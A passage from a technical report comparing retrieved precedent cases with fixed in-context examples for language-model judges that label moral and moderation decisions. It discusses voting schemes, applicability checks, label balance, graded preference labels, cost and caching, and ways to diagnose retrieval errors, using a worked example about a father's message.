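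Some participants worked from written rules and others from 15 retrieved cases. The researchers also ran this comparison with a language model, GPT-4 Turbo, in place of the participants. For Reddit, the correct answer was what the moderators had done. For toxicity, it was the average rating from people with the same experience, rounded to a whole number. The table shows how many percentage points more accurate the binding vote was than the written rules.

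| Group | Gain for people | Gain for the language model |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity: seen, never targeted | 16.7 | 23.6 |
| Toxicity: seen and targeted | 19.1 | 20.8 |
| Reddit: Coronavirus | 23.3 | 23.9 |
| Reddit: Games | 16.0 | 32.9 |
| Reddit: AmItheAsshole | 3.3 (not significant) | 10.6 (not significant) |

The task was to decide whether moderators should remove a comment from AmItheAsshole, a forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. Chen and Zhang suggest that precedents helped less there because the forum's moderators were lenient even about ambiguous comments. Nobody in the experiment judged the conflicts themselves, so the result is weak evidence either way about moral verdicts.

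The gains are large, but the samples were small. The human tests used batches of ten cases, and the Coronavirus result comes from a single batch. Each group was also tested for significance separately. After correcting for the five tests with Holm's method, the language model's four gains remain significant, but at most one of the gains for people does. GPT-4 Turbo is also an old model, and a current one might apply the written rules better, which would shrink the gap.

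The participants who used precedents also gave their own final decision, which didn't have to match the cases they had accepted. In four of the five groups, these advisory precedents did not lead to significantly more accurate decisions than written rules. The exception was again AmItheAsshole, where accuracy was 20 points higher. Chen and Zhang conclude that it matters whether precedents are binding. Their results point that way, but the paper reports no direct test of binding against advisory precedents. A significant gain over written rules for one and a non-significant gain for the other do not establish a difference between them.

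They tested advisory precedents only with people, because 15 cases would not fit into the language model's context window. Current models can fit 15 cases of this length. Whether they do better with binding precedents than with advisory ones is therefore an open question that would be easy to test.

Chen and Zhang also plotted two reference lines. One shows the best achievable choice among the retrieved cases, counting a new case as correct if at least one retrieved case has the right decision. This standard is very generous when the choice is between "keep" and "remove", because any window that contains one of each passes automatically. The line is useful mainly for showing how often no retrieved case has the right decision, since no applicability check can then find the right answer.

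The other line is a plain vote of all the retrieved cases, with no check. The distance between this line and case law grounding shows how much the check contributes. This is the more important comparison for anyone deciding whether to use the check, which takes 15 language model calls for each new case. The paper doesn't report whether the distance is statistically significant.

### A vote without a language model

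CaseLaw, the moderation system from Xiaohongshu, dispenses with the language model after retrieval. A model has already extracted the fields that the program embeds, and from then on everything is arithmetic. Each stored case cᵢ has its own similarity threshold τᵢ. If sᵢ is its cosine similarity to the new post, the cases that may vote are

V = {cᵢ among the k nearest cases: sᵢ ≥ τᵢ}

Each case in V counts as one vote for its label, and the label with the most votes wins. If two labels tie, the program picks the one whose cases have the higher mean similarity. If V is empty, or the labels also tie on mean similarity, a person decides. Lu and colleagues saw no remaining ties when they retrieved 16 cases from a library of 40,000.

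The thresholds are separate because some cases are better guides than others. A post whose hostility is only implied can resemble many harmless posts, so it needs a high threshold. Lu and colleagues chose each threshold by trying different values on a validation set and weighing the violations caught against the safe posts wrongly flagged.

This design adapts easily when the rules change. The researchers added exemptions that changed the correct label for 10,000 of their 50,000 posts, such as one for factual accounts of a single person's behaviour. They relabelled the affected cases and left everything else alone. Average precision across the four risk levels fell only from 84.6% to 82.9%, compared with a fall from 77.2% to 65.1% for a model they had fine-tuned on the task.

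The thresholds would be hard to copy in a moral case bank, because calibrating one requires several labelled examples near the stored case, and a bank with two or three cases on a question won't have them. The vote also depends on having many cases. When Lu and colleagues cut the library from 40,000 cases to 1,000, average recall fell from 83.6% to 60.7%.

### The father's message under each design

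The toy embeddings in the previous section gave the father's message a similarity of 0.88 to case D, 0.80 to C, 0.71 to A and 0.60 to B. Suppose case E, the surprise party, scores 0.55. The thresholds below are invented too. A decision of "fine" or "allowed" counts for Response 1, and "wrong" counts for Response 2.

| Case | Similarity | Counts for | Threshold | Reaches it | Applies to the father |
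|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D: condolence card | 0.88 | Response 1 | 0.90 | No | No, it involves no untruth |
| C: pet insurer | 0.80 | Response 2 | 0.85 | No | No, the lie was for money |
| A: dementia patient | 0.71 | Response 1 | 0.70 | Yes | No, the father can retain the truth |
| B: hidden diagnosis | 0.60 | Response 2 | 0.60 | Yes | Yes |
| E: surprise party | 0.55 | Response 1 | 0.75 | No | No, he may not be glad to find out |

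A plain vote of all five cases favours Response 1 by three to two. Two of those three votes come from the case about a card, which contains no lie, and the case about a party, which raises a different question. A plain vote of the three nearest cases also favours Response 1, by two to one.

With the thresholds, only A and B can vote, and they tie. A has the higher similarity, so the label is again Response 1. Raising A's threshold to 0.75 would reverse this result, but it could cause mistakes elsewhere, because a threshold can't require that the match be in competence. For example, a message telling a dementia patient that a dead dog is well might score only 0.73 against A, and A should count there.

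The applicability check leaves only B, so the label is Response 2. This depends on fetching enough cases. With a window of three, the judge would see only D, C and A and reject them all. Under Chen and Zhang's rule for an empty set, the label would then come from the nearest case, the condolence card, and would be Response 1. CaseLaw's rule of sending the question to a person when no retrieved case applies is much safer for moral questions.

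The result also depends on how strictly the judge applies the check. If the panel's reason in case B was that the mother still had decisions to make, B would not bind under Horty's rule, and a person would have to decide this case too.

### When a language model improves on the vote

Mishra and colleagues compared a language model with a plain vote of the same retrieved cases. They scored both with weighted F1, which combines precision and recall and ranges from 0 to 1. On reports of political violence, the small model Mistral-7B scored 0.548 with written definitions alone and 0.774 with definitions and 20 retrieved examples. A plain vote of those examples scored 0.760. The vote therefore achieved 93% of the improvement that the model gained from the examples, and 75% on manifesto sentences.

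The language model helped most when the retrieved examples were split between labels. Mishra and colleagues tested this on the quarter of manifesto sentences whose two leading labels had the most equal support. Llama-3.3-70B labeled 49.2% of these correctly, compared with 28.9% for the vote. When all the retrieved examples had the same label, the vote was more accurate, at 93.8% compared with 89.2% for the model.

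*Beyond the Vote* (Wang, Nie and colleagues, 2026) found much the same with 19 datasets of tabular records, such as medical and financial data. It compared four language models with a vote of the eight nearest records, in which closer records counted for more. The vote had the highest average accuracy, at 85.5%, and the best language model reached 85.3%. When the eight records split four to four, three of the four models beat the vote, by up to 3.6 points. When the split ranged from five to three to seven to one, the vote beat all four models.

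If the retrieved cases all have the same label, the method used to combine them may hardly affect the result. In *The Alchemy of Thought* (2026), GPT-4o-mini and a plain vote gave the same answer on 99.4% of the news articles whose retrieved examples shared a label.

These results suggest that a system could save computation by letting the vote decide unanimous cases and using a language model for the rest. This would work less well for moral cases than for news articles. Two articles about football are both about sport, so their similarity is good evidence that they share a label. But two cases about dead dogs may raise unrelated moral questions, and five retrieved cases could have the same decision on a different question from the one the new case raises. The applicability check is therefore worth keeping for moral cases even when all the decisions match. All the models in these comparisons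 were fairly small or old, and stronger ones may improve on the vote by more.

### How many cases to retrieve

Chen and Zhang say in their abstract that larger retrieval windows were beneficial, but they are more cautious in the body of the paper. They compared windows of 1, 3, 5, 10 and 15 cases and found no consistent relationship between window size (k) and accuracy, and no significant difference between neighbouring values. Accuracy seemed to level off at three to five cases for some groups, but was still rising at ten for Games. Windows of one or three gave erratic results. They advise against very small windows, which seems right because nobody can tell in advance where accuracy will level off on a new task.

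Other studies show clearer gains, mostly from the first few cases. Chen and colleagues tested Class-RAG with different numbers of examples, and Lu and colleagues did the same with CaseLaw. The last two rows come from Mishra and colleagues' tests of Mistral-7B.

| Task | Measure | Score by number of retrieved cases |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe prompts from I2P++, plain and disguised | Area under the precision-recall curve | 0.303 with none, 0.632 with 2, 0.677 with 4, 0.721 with 8 |
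| Xiaohongshu posts | Precision on safe posts | 77% with 4, 85% with 16, 87% with 24 |
| Reports of political violence | Weighted F1 | 0.548 with none, 0.744 with 3, 0.774 with 20 |
| Manifesto sentences | Weighted F1 | 0.404 with none, 0.549 with 3, 0.546 with 20 |

All of these banks held thousands of cases close to the test items. A moral case bank will be sparser, so the right number of cases to retrieve depends more on what happens after retrieval. In a plain vote, every case beyond the few relevant ones adds noise. An applicability check can discard the irrelevant cases, so the developer can search further down the list, where B was.

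Wider searches still let in more false precedents, because the check sometimes accepts irrelevant cases. Suppose two cases in the bank are relevant and the judge wrongly accepts 5% of irrelevant ones, with each mistake independent of the others. With 15 candidates, there is about a 49% chance of at least one false precedent. With 50 candidates, the chance is about 91%, and the expected number of false precedents is 2.4, enough to outvote the two relevant cases. A developer who wants to search widely therefore needs a strict check, or a second check on the cases that pass the first.

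### Equal numbers from each label

A developer can also fetch equal numbers of cases with each decision, as Class-RAG does. The main argument for this is that an unbalanced set of examples can bias the judge. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026) had a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, judge answers to questions about videos after seeing four worked examples. In one dataset, people accepted 56.5% of the answers. The model accepted about 55% when it saw two accepted and two rejected examples, and 86% when it saw three accepted and one rejected. Seeing three rejected examples and one accepted did not make it harsher.

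Only one set of examples had that tilt towards acceptance, and it also contained a different mix of questions, so the size of the effect is uncertain. But a moral case bank in which most decisions are "fine" carries a plausible risk of making the judge lenient.

Retrieving equal numbers of cases for each label also has a drawback, because the search must skip close cases with a common label to reach distant ones with a rare label. Mishra and colleagues held the number of examples constant and found that taking the nearest ones regardless of label was significantly better on two of three tasks. Those tasks had 12 and 49 categories, so equal numbers meant including many irrelevant examples. The loss should be smaller with only two possible decisions.

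Retrieving the same number of cases for each label doesn't work with a plain vote, because the vote always ties. Balancing the labels in the library works better. When Lu and colleagues kept their library at 40,000 cases but made the most common label eight times as frequent as the rarest, the lowest recall for any label fell from 76.6% to 51.4%.

Equal retrieval works best with an applicability check. Equal retrieval ensures that the judge sees the nearest cases on both sides, and the check lets it reject any that don't apply. For the father's message, retrieving two cases from each side would give D and A for Response 1 and C and B for Response 2. This brings B into the set of four, along with A, the most important case to compare it with.

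### When the applicable cases disagree

If the judge accepts both A and B, counting votes or picking the nearer case produces a label but ignores what their disagreement might mean. Chen and Zhang acknowledge that in law such a conflict would prompt further reasoning, and that their tie-break is a deliberate simplification.

When two retrieved cases have opposite verdicts, it is most useful to look for a fact that separates them. The judge can receive both cases with their reasons, then identify which difference explains the verdicts and which side of it the new case is on. For A and B, it should identify competence as the difference. In the studies above, language models also did best against the vote in this situation. If the judge finds no such fact, one of the decisions may be outdated or mistaken, and a reviewer should look at the pair. Near-copies can also make a conflict look more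 one-sided than it is, because their votes are correlated.

Sometimes people simply disagree. A graded label then represents the situation better than a verdict does. If n₁ accepted cases favour Response 1 and n₂ favour Response 2, a simple formula for the label is

p = (n₂ + 1) / (n₁ + n₂ + 2)

where p is the probability that Response 2 is better. The formula gives each side one imaginary vote, so that a few precedents never produce certainty. Case B alone gives p = 0.67, three cases to none give 0.80, and one against one gives 0.50. Ten against ten also gives 0.50, although that would be a well-documented dispute and one against one is close to ignorance. The developer should therefore record the counts as well as p.

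Graded labels are harmful if the judge uses them instead of looking for a fact that distinguishes the cases. If the judge accepts A and B for every message to a sick parent, it will label all such pairs 0.50. A model trained on those labels would learn to be indifferent about lying both to competent parents and to parents with dementia, even though the bank contained a clear answer for each.

Ratings on a scale need different treatment, because a vote ignores their order. If five accepted posts have toxicity ratings of 1, 1, 3, 4 and 5, the most common rating is 1, although most of the ratings are higher. The median is 3, which takes the order into account, and the spread would show that the precedents disagree. Chen and Zhang used the most common value for both of their tasks.

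### From single responses to preference pairs

Most of the systems in this section judge one item at a time, but a reward model usually learns from pairs. The simplest adaptation is to judge each response separately, with its own retrieved cases, and compare the verdicts. If Response 1 is judged wrong and Response 2 fine, Response 2 is better. It is risky to judge only Response 1 and infer from case B that Response 2 must be good. Response 2 could offer a truthful but cruel message, or lecture a user who only wanted help with wording, and detecting those faults requires other precedents.

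This also shows a gap in the five invented cases, which record what people did, while the label concerns what an assistant wrote for someone else. Whether an assistant should help a son lie to his father is a different question from whether the son may lie. A bank for AI feedback should store prompts and responses, along with decisions about the responses.

If both responses are fine, or both are wrong, the separate verdicts give no preference. The developer can then ask for a direct comparison and allow a tie, as one judging prompt in *TrustJudge* (2025) does. Ties can go into training as graded labels. If d is the reward model's score for Response 2 minus its score for Response 1, the loss for a pair is

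loss = −p × log σ(d) − (1 − p) × log(1 − σ(d))

This loss is lowest when σ(d) = p, which means d = log(p / (1 − p)). A label of 0.50 pulls the two scores together, 0.67 pushes them toward a gap of about 0.7, and 0.80 toward a gap of about 1.4. With a label of exactly 1, the loss has no minimum, so training keeps pushing the scores apart. Leaving tied pairs out of the data, instead of labelling them 0.50, gives the reward model no signal that the two responses are equally good.

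A developer can also give uncertain pairs less influence. *GFRIEND* (2025) replaces the two-way label with several levels of preference and weights each pair by how far apart its responses are. In a case bank, the weight could depend on how many precedents the judge accepted and how well they agreed.

The alternative is to store pairs as cases, so that each precedent records which of two responses people preferred and why. This captures differences that separate verdicts miss, such as when two messages are both acceptable but one is kinder. But a close precedent then has to resemble the new pair in the prompt and both responses, and few stored pairs will. It would make sense to store mostly single verdicts and add pairs for questions where ties are common.

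## Retrieved cases compared with fixed examples in the prompt

A case bank takes a lot of work because people have to decide the cases, keep them current and build a search that finds the right ones. Before taking this on, a developer should ask whether a few good, fixed examples in the judge's prompt would work as well.

A fair test would change only how the developer picks the examples. Both versions would use the same judge, the same rule set and the same number of examples from the same pool of labelled cases. Otherwise a difference could come from better labels or a longer prompt. The fixed examples should also be well chosen, because a sensible developer wouldn't pick them at random. Most published comparisons lack a well-chosen fixed set, and none of the studies below compares the two methods on moral judgments of AI responses.

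### What fixed examples do to a judge

Lee and colleagues picked good examples by hand to cover a range of topics, then measured how often the judge's labels matched human preferences.

| Examples in the prompt | Summaries (%) | Helpfulness (%) | Harmlessness (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.1 | 67.8 | 69.4 |
| One | 76.0 | 67.1 | 71.7 |
| Two | 75.7 | 66.8 | 72.1 |

On the summary and helpfulness tasks, each added example lowered agreement. The drops with one or two examples could be noise, but the drop with eight is too large for that. With more detailed instructions, eight examples lowered agreement on summaries from 77.4% to 69.8%. To check whether a poor choice of examples was the cause, the researchers tried ten random choices of a single example, and none beat the prompt without one. They suggest that the judge could already do these two tasks and that the examples interfered.

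Harmlessness is the closest of the three to moral judgment. Two examples raised agreement on it by 2.7 points, but when the judge had detailed instructions and reasoned in writing before answering, they lowered agreement from 70.1% to 69.2%.

That judge was PaLM 2, a model from 2023, but examples can harm newer models too. In *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B was right 58.3% of the time without examples and 55.9% with them. When the researchers blocked the model from attending to the examples but kept the prompt just as long, accuracy rose to 59.3%. The content of the examples therefore lowered accuracy, at least in the one compressed copy of the model they tested.

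*UDHRBench* (Raad, Morssy and colleagues, 2026) is the study of fixed examples closest to this report's subject. It asked four chatbots 1,124 questions about human rights, such as whether a state may accept a death-row prisoner's offer to take part in medical experiments. Two experts divided the answers between them and labelled each as aligned with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, misaligned or partially aligned. Four judges then labelled the answers twice, first from written instructions alone and then with four examples added. The examples were a clear and a borderline case for each of the two main labels.

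The table gives weighted F1 on the clear answers and a leniency score on the 711 borderline ones. Leniency is the percentage of borderline answers the judge called aligned minus the percentage it called misaligned.

| Judge | F1, no examples | F1, four examples | Leniency, no examples | Leniency, four examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.890 | 0.898 | −24.6 | −17.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.883 | 0.895 | −10.0 | −6.6 |
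| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.885 | 0.881 | +5.8 | +17.3 |
| Fanar | 0.816 | 0.862 | +81.6 | +52.2 |

F1 barely changed for three of the judges. The examples mainly changed how strict the judges were. Three became more lenient, while Fanar, a Qatari model that had accepted almost everything, became much stricter. The examples also increased agreement beyond chance between every pair of judges, from 0.69 to 0.77 for GPT-4o-mini and Gemini.

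Changing a judge's strictness helps if the judge is consistently too lenient or too harsh. It would not help much with the father's message, where the judge has to tell case A from case B. However, the study tried only one set of examples, and the two experts who labelled the answers had also written the questions.

The performance of a fixed set can depend on which examples it contains. *SMARTER* (2025) had GPT-5-chat sort implicit hate speech into six types, with 16 examples of each type in the prompt. Over three random draws of examples, its score ranged from 0.29 to 0.51. A developer who gets a poor result from one fixed set has therefore learned little about fixed sets in general.

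### Picking the nearest examples for each query

Retrieving examples for each query is one way to avoid depending on a single draw of examples. In *What Makes Good In-Context Examples for GPT-3?*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021) embedded a pool of labelled examples and gave GPT-3 the ones nearest to each query. On 100 factual questions, GPT-3 answered 46% correctly with the ten nearest examples and 31% with the ten farthest. When it classified film reviews as positive or negative, its accuracy averaged 88.0% with random examples and rose to 92.0% with three retrieved ones. Retrieving the examples with an embedding model trained on the same kind of task raised accuracy to 93.4%.

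The film test compared retrieval with examples drawn at random for each review, so the result is little evidence of how retrieval compares with a carefully chosen set. In another sentiment test, Liu and colleagues tried five random sets of examples and got accuracies between 86.9% and 95.8%. Retrieval would have had little room to improve on the best of those sets.

Grading students' answers is closer to judging AI responses. *Language Models are Few-Shot Graders* (Zhao, Silva and Poulsen, 2025) compared graders given no examples, five random examples or the five most similar ones, all from the same pool. Averaged over three datasets, the correlation between GPT-4o's grades and the instructors' was 0.58 without examples, 0.74 with random ones and 0.82 with the most similar. For o1-preview, a model that reasons at length before answering, retrieval helped on two datasets and hurt slightly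 on the third, and its overall advantage over random examples was just short of statistically significant. The researchers tested o1-preview on a much smaller sample, so it is unclear whether reasoning models benefit less.

Retrieval was easy here because the pool contained other students' answers to the same question, and an answer that closely resembles another usually deserves the same mark. Conversations with an AI assistant can closely resemble each other and still deserve different judgments, as the condolence card in case D showed.

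Moderation is a harder test. *Selective Demonstration Retrieval for Improved Implicit Hate Speech Detection* (2025) reports that random examples barely helped a small model recognise implicit hate speech, while adapting retrieval to each post clearly helped. But this study, too, compared retrieval with random examples.

### A fixed set chosen with care

*Optimizing In-Context Demonstrations for LLM-based Automated Grading* (Chu, Li and colleagues, 2026) came closest to a fair test. Every version used GPT-4o-mini as the grader, with the same instructions, rubric and initial pool of graded answers. Some versions used one fixed set of examples for all the answers being graded, and one retrieved the examples nearest to each answer.

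The GUIDE method builds a fixed set of examples around boundary pairs, which are pairs of answers that an embedding model rates as very similar (a cosine of at least 0.7) but that earned different marks. For each example, a language model explains why it deserves its mark rather than the one above or below. GUIDE then tests sets of 4 to 16 examples on held-out answers, using the results so far to predict which set is worth trying next. It repeats the whole process for five rounds, with new explanations each time.

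| Examples given to the grader | Physics (% correct) | Chemistry (% correct) | Maths teaching (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random fixed set | 75 | 58 | 59 |
| Fixed set chosen for variety | 73 | 62 | 60 |
| Nearest examples, retrieved for each answer | 78 | 58 | 52 |
| Fixed set built by GUIDE | 92 | 80 | 71 |

Retrieval did no better overall than a random fixed set of examples, and GUIDE beat both by a wide margin. Chu and colleagues think retrieval tends to return answers with the same keywords, which do not show the grader what separates one mark from the next.

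The final test for each grading task had only about 33 to 63 student answers, so the small differences between retrieval and the random set could be chance. The retrieval version used a small, old embedding model. GUIDE had better explanations and many rounds of trial and error, so its lead doesn't come from the choice of examples alone. Despite these limits, this comparison is the best evidence that a developer should not dismiss fixed examples after trying a few at random.

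Cases A and B are the kind of pair GUIDE selects. A fixed prompt that contained both, with a note that the patient in A could not retain the truth and the mother in B could, would work very well for the father's message but would not help with a question about breaking a promise or reporting a colleague. Each of GUIDE's sets covered a single grading task, and 16 examples make at most eight separate pairs. A judge of AI responses would need many such sets and would still have to retrieve the right one for each query.

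In essay grading, fixed examples worked almost as well as the better of two retrieval settings. Kubesch, Huber and Havas (2026), in *Evaluating Austrian A-Level German Essays with Large Language Models*, had Llama 3.3 70B grade 101 school-leaving exams. Agreement with the human grade, again corrected for chance, was 0.29 without reference texts. It was 0.46 with a fixed set of the best, an average and the worst text, 0.47 with the four most similar texts, and 0.38 with the seven most similar.

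The order of presentation mattered, however. In another version, the model predicted the grade of each reference text and then received the correct one before seeing the next text. Retrieved texts often led to wrong grades in this version because the model's grades drifted towards those of the last texts it had read, while the fixed set kept its grading consistent. No set-up matched more than a third of the final grades, so the study can't show which method works better for a model that grades accurately.

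Very close examples carry another risk. On two question-answering tasks, *Training-Free Long-Context Scaling of Large Language Models* (2024) found that the nearest examples gave the worst results, possibly because the model copied their answers. Copying from a true precedent would be harmless, but a case like C matches the father's message only on the surface, so copying its answer would do harm.

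### Precedents against a full list of rules

*Customize Multi-modal RAI Guardrails with Precedent-based predictions* (Yang, Tran and colleagues, 2025) tested precedents on images that might break any of 11 content rules. For each of 16 labelled images per rule, a model wrote a caption, a decision and a reason. If the decision was wrong, the model criticised its caption, rewrote it and tried again. Only records with the correct decision went into the bank of precedents. For a new image, the program retrieved the most relevant precedent and put its rule and reason into the prompt.

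GPT-4o's F1 was 0.584 with a prompt that listed and defined all 11 rules, and 0.726 with retrieved precedents. The rules prompt contained no fixed set of examples, so this compares precedents with rules. That prompt also left the model to work out which rule mattered. When Yang and colleagues tested one rule at a time, F1 was 0.712 with the rule and 0.771 with precedents, and the gap shrank from 0.142 to 0.059. More than half of the original gain therefore seems to come from pointing the model to the right rule.

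This is useful in itself because many developers' rule sets are far longer than 11 items, and stored cases that name the rule they were decided under can serve as an index. The index would help least where the rules conflict or don't cover a case, which is where a developer most wants precedents.

The researchers also varied how similar a precedent had to be before the program could use it. With LLaVA, an open model, using the nearest precedent, however dissimilar, raised F1 by 0.112. Requiring a caption similarity of at least 0.8 raised it by 0.170. Matching images instead of captions raised it by 0.190 at a threshold of 0.7 and by 0.214 at 0.8. These gains are much larger than the 0.061 that LLaVA achieved in the main experiment, so the data must have differed, and the ranking of the settings is more informative than the size of the gains.

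A threshold only helps if the similarity score reflects the right feature. In the invented embeddings for the father's message, a threshold of 0.8 would keep the condolence card and pet insurer cases and discard both cases about sick people.

### When the rules change

CaseLaw, Xiaohongshu's voting system, lost little precision when new exemptions changed a fifth of the labels. Lu and colleagues tested several alternatives on the same change. One is called "fixed few-shot", which is misleading here because it retrieves different examples for each post, from the same initial library as CaseLaw, and gives them to a language model. The labels stay fixed because nobody updates them when the rules change.

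| Method | Average precision before the change (%) | Average precision after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Language model with the rules and no examples | 49.8 | 45.9 |
| Language model with retrieved examples, old labels kept | 64.9 | 54.1 |
| CaseLaw, labels updated | 84.6 | 82.9 |

CaseLaw was already 19.7 points ahead before the change, when both systems had the same correct labels, so that lead must come from how it describes cases and counts votes. After the change, the lead grew to 28.8 points, so outdated labels account for at most about nine points of it. The true figure may be lower, because the model given the rules without examples also did worse after the change, which suggests that the new boundaries were harder to apply.

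The experiment shows that outdated labels lead to worse judgments. It doesn't show that a case bank works better under new rules than a short fixed prompt, because someone can review the prompt's dozen examples in an afternoon. Xiaohongshu's moderators had to find the affected posts among tens of thousands. They searched by keyword and for cases similar to a few typical examples, then read the results and corrected labels and reasons by hand. A large bank can illustrate more of a new rule's exceptions than a dozen examples, but only after someone has made these corrections.

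### Putting the whole bank in the prompt

The five invented cases would fit into any judge's prompt, so retrieval would only add the risk of missing case B. Much larger banks of cases now fit too. If a case takes 300 tokens (words or pieces of words), 1,000 cases take 300,000, and some models accept several million.

The choice of examples matters less as their number grows. *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* (2024) found that retrieval was far better than random selection in short prompts. In the longest prompts, using one random set for every query lowered scores by at most 5 points, and by only 1.8 points with 2,000 examples on a task of sorting questions by type. *Revisiting In-Context Learning with Long Context Language Models* (2024) tested 18 datasets and found no significant gain from elaborate selection methods over random choice.

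A fixed prompt also has a large cost advantage, because the model can process it once and store the result, which engineers call caching. Retrieved examples change with every query, so the model has to process them afresh. Golchin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Compute-Optimal Many-Shot In-Context Learning*, estimate the cost from attention, the operation in which a model relates each token to the others. For a prompt of n tokens, it grows roughly as

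cost without caching ∝ n²

cost with caching ∝ m × n

where m is the number of tokens that are new for this query. Caching therefore divides the cost by n/m.

Golchin and colleagues used caching to combine retrieved cases with fixed examples. Their prompts held up to 200 examples. The 20 most similar to the query were retrieved, and the rest were fixed and cached. Suppose each case has 300 tokens and the query has 1,000. A prompt with 200 cases then has 61,000 tokens, but only 7,000 are new, so caching cuts the cost by a factor of almost nine. On tasks such as logical inference and choosing software tools, this mixture matched or beat the best other method. In one variant, they chose the cached examples to represent the main clusters of expected queries. A developer could do the same with clusters of real conversations.

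These studies covered classification, reasoning and similar tasks with settled answers. In a moral case bank, a single precedent among a thousand may decide the matter, and a random sample would probably omit it. Including the entire bank avoids that problem, but the judge then has to find that precedent among hundreds of irrelevant decisions. If it misses the precedent, the developer has no list of retrieved candidates in which to spot the mistake. A developer who uses whole-bank prompts should at least require the judge to name the cases it relied on, and test how often it finds the right ones on examples where they are known.

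### Cost, correction and uniformity

Retrieval adds little time to a single label. Databricks reports that searching the memory in MemAlign adds 0.8 to 1 second per item. Labeling 100,000 items one at a time would therefore take at most 28 hours longer, and running many at once would reduce the delay. The delay matters more when the judge scores responses during reinforcement learning, because training has to wait for the scores. Checking 15 candidates one by one, as in case law grounding, takes far longer than the search.

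Preparing a good fixed set also costs money. GUIDE costs $5 to $8 per grading task. Databricks reports that MemAlign learned from up to 50 examples for about $0.03 in 40 seconds, while programs that automatically rewrite the judge's prompt cost $1 to $5 and took 9 to 85 minutes. People's time costs far more. At Xiaohongshu, reviewers independently checked a tenth of the labels in each of five rounds, and moderators had to redo the work unless agreement exceeded 95%. Retrieval and fixed examples both need reliable labels, but a few hundred can be enough for a fixed set.

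A reviewer auditing a judge that uses fixed examples can read the whole set in a few minutes and know every example that could have influenced a label. With retrieval, nobody can read every case the judge draws on, but someone who disputes a label can see the few past decisions retrieved for it. Those decisions are a more reliable record of the basis for the label when precedents are binding, because a judge may ignore advisory ones.

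Retrieval makes local corrections easier. If reviewers overturn case B, the change affects only queries that retrieve B. Replacing one example in a fixed prompt can alter verdicts on all queries, because a few examples can change how strict a judge is overall, as they did in UDHRBench. The developer then has to retest the judge on unrelated questions. This broad effect is useful when the fault is general, such as when a judge is too lenient.

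The strongest argument for fixed examples is that the judge sees the same ones for every query. Retrieval supplies different cases each time, and the judge's standard may change with the cases. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that judges change their criteria from one pair of answers to the next, even when the question is the same. Having the judge write its criteria once per question and apply them to every pair substantially reduced the problem.

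The same remedy works for retrieved cases. If a program searches separately for each response, the truthful message to the father might retrieve cases about tactless honesty, while the false one retrieves cases about kind lies. The verdicts could then differ because of the cases rather than the responses. The program should search once per prompt, or pool the results for both responses, and judge both against the same set.

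Showing a judge the same examples for every query can still treat queries unequally. A fixed set with three cases about medical honesty and none about money gives the judge more guidance on medical honesty than on money. If the search is good, retrieval gives similar queries similar precedents, which is closer to what people mean by treating like cases alike.

### When to use which

A fixed set of examples is the better choice for a narrow and stable task, such as deciding whether responses to medical questions are honest. The developer should build it from pairs of cases that look alike but have opposite verdicts, explain the difference in each pair, and test several sets against a prompt with no examples. If a strong judge does just as well without examples, the developer should leave them out.

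Retrieval makes more sense when the questions vary too widely for a dozen examples to cover, when individual decisions often change, or when someone must be able to trace a label to particular decisions. It needs a bank of past cases with good coverage and a search that finds cases by the moral question they raise. The results from grading suggest that, without these, retrieval may do no better than a fixed set of randomly chosen examples.

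A bank of up to a few hundred cases can go into a cached prompt in full, which removes the search and its errors. For a larger bank, the mixture that Golchin and colleagues tested looks like the most promising design for moral judgments. The cached part would hold the rule set and contrasting pairs like A and B for the most common questions, and the search would add the cases nearest to each query. Before paying for a large bank, a developer could have a panel of people label a few hundred responses and compare how well this mixture and the best fixed set match those labels.

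## How a retrieval error becomes a wrong label

Suppose reviewers have agreed that Response 2, the truthful message, is the better answer to the request about the father's dog, but the judge labels Response 1 as better. The developer can't tell from the label what went wrong. If the case bank holds nothing about deceiving sick people, someone has to decide new cases. If it holds case B but the search missed it, deciding new cases would waste money.

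### Five faults and their tests

| Fault | How it could happen to the father's message | Test |
|---|---|---|
| No relevant case exists | Nobody has decided B or anything like it | Have people look through the bank without the search program |
| A relevant case exists, but the search doesn't fetch it | B ranks fourth and the window holds three cases | Add B by hand and judge again |
| The search fetches a misleading case | D, the condolence card, counts for Response 1 | Remove D and judge again |
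| A stored decision is wrong or outdated | Someone recorded B as "fine" | Judge B from the rest of the bank and compare |
| The judge misapplies a good case | The judge reads B but finds the father incompetent | Show the judge B alone |

All of these tests need query cases whose correct labels people have already settled. A language model's labels can vary between runs, so a developer should repeat each run before attributing a changed label to the case that was added or removed.

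A quick first check is to see whether any fetched case supports the right answer. Mishra and colleagues report that, in their political texts, the right label appeared among the fetched examples for 97.0% of the reports of violence and 83.5% of the manifesto sentences. Averages like these can hide serious gaps. For one rare type of protest, the right label appeared for only 12% of the articles.

With two possible labels, this check is too easy to pass, as it was in Chen and Zhang's study. A moral case bank needs a stricter version that requires at least one fetched case to raise the same question and support the right answer. If none does, people have to search the rest of the bank by hand to find out whether it has no such case or the search failed to fetch one.

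A developer can test whether a case changed the outcome by removing it and repeating the vote. In the earlier example, the three nearest cases were D, C and A, and a plain vote chose Response 1 by two to one. Without D, the three nearest cases are C, A and B, and the vote chooses Response 2 by two to one, so D changed the outcome. But one of the two votes for Response 2 comes from C, which is about lying to an insurer, so the new label is right partly by luck. The developer should therefore check which cases produced the label as well as whether it changed.

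Removing a single case can also fail to reveal a fault. If the bank holds three similar cases about condolence cards, another takes D's place when D is removed, and the label stays the same. Removing near-copies as a group works better.

To find bad decisions in the bank, a developer can hide each stored case in turn, have the judge decide it from the others, and flag any disagreement. Suppose 100 of 2,000 stored decisions are wrong and the judge gets 80% of cases right, whether or not the stored decision is correct. It will flag 80 of the 100 wrong decisions and 380 of the 1,900 correct ones. Reviewers then read 460 cases instead of 2,000, but most of the flagged decisions are correct. They still need to decide each flagged case themselves rather than adopt the judge's answer, because the right decision for an unusual case like A will often differ from its neighbours' decisions.

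Searching for identical texts with different decisions takes less work. Mishra and colleagues found 40 such texts among about 4,700 protest articles that people had labelled.

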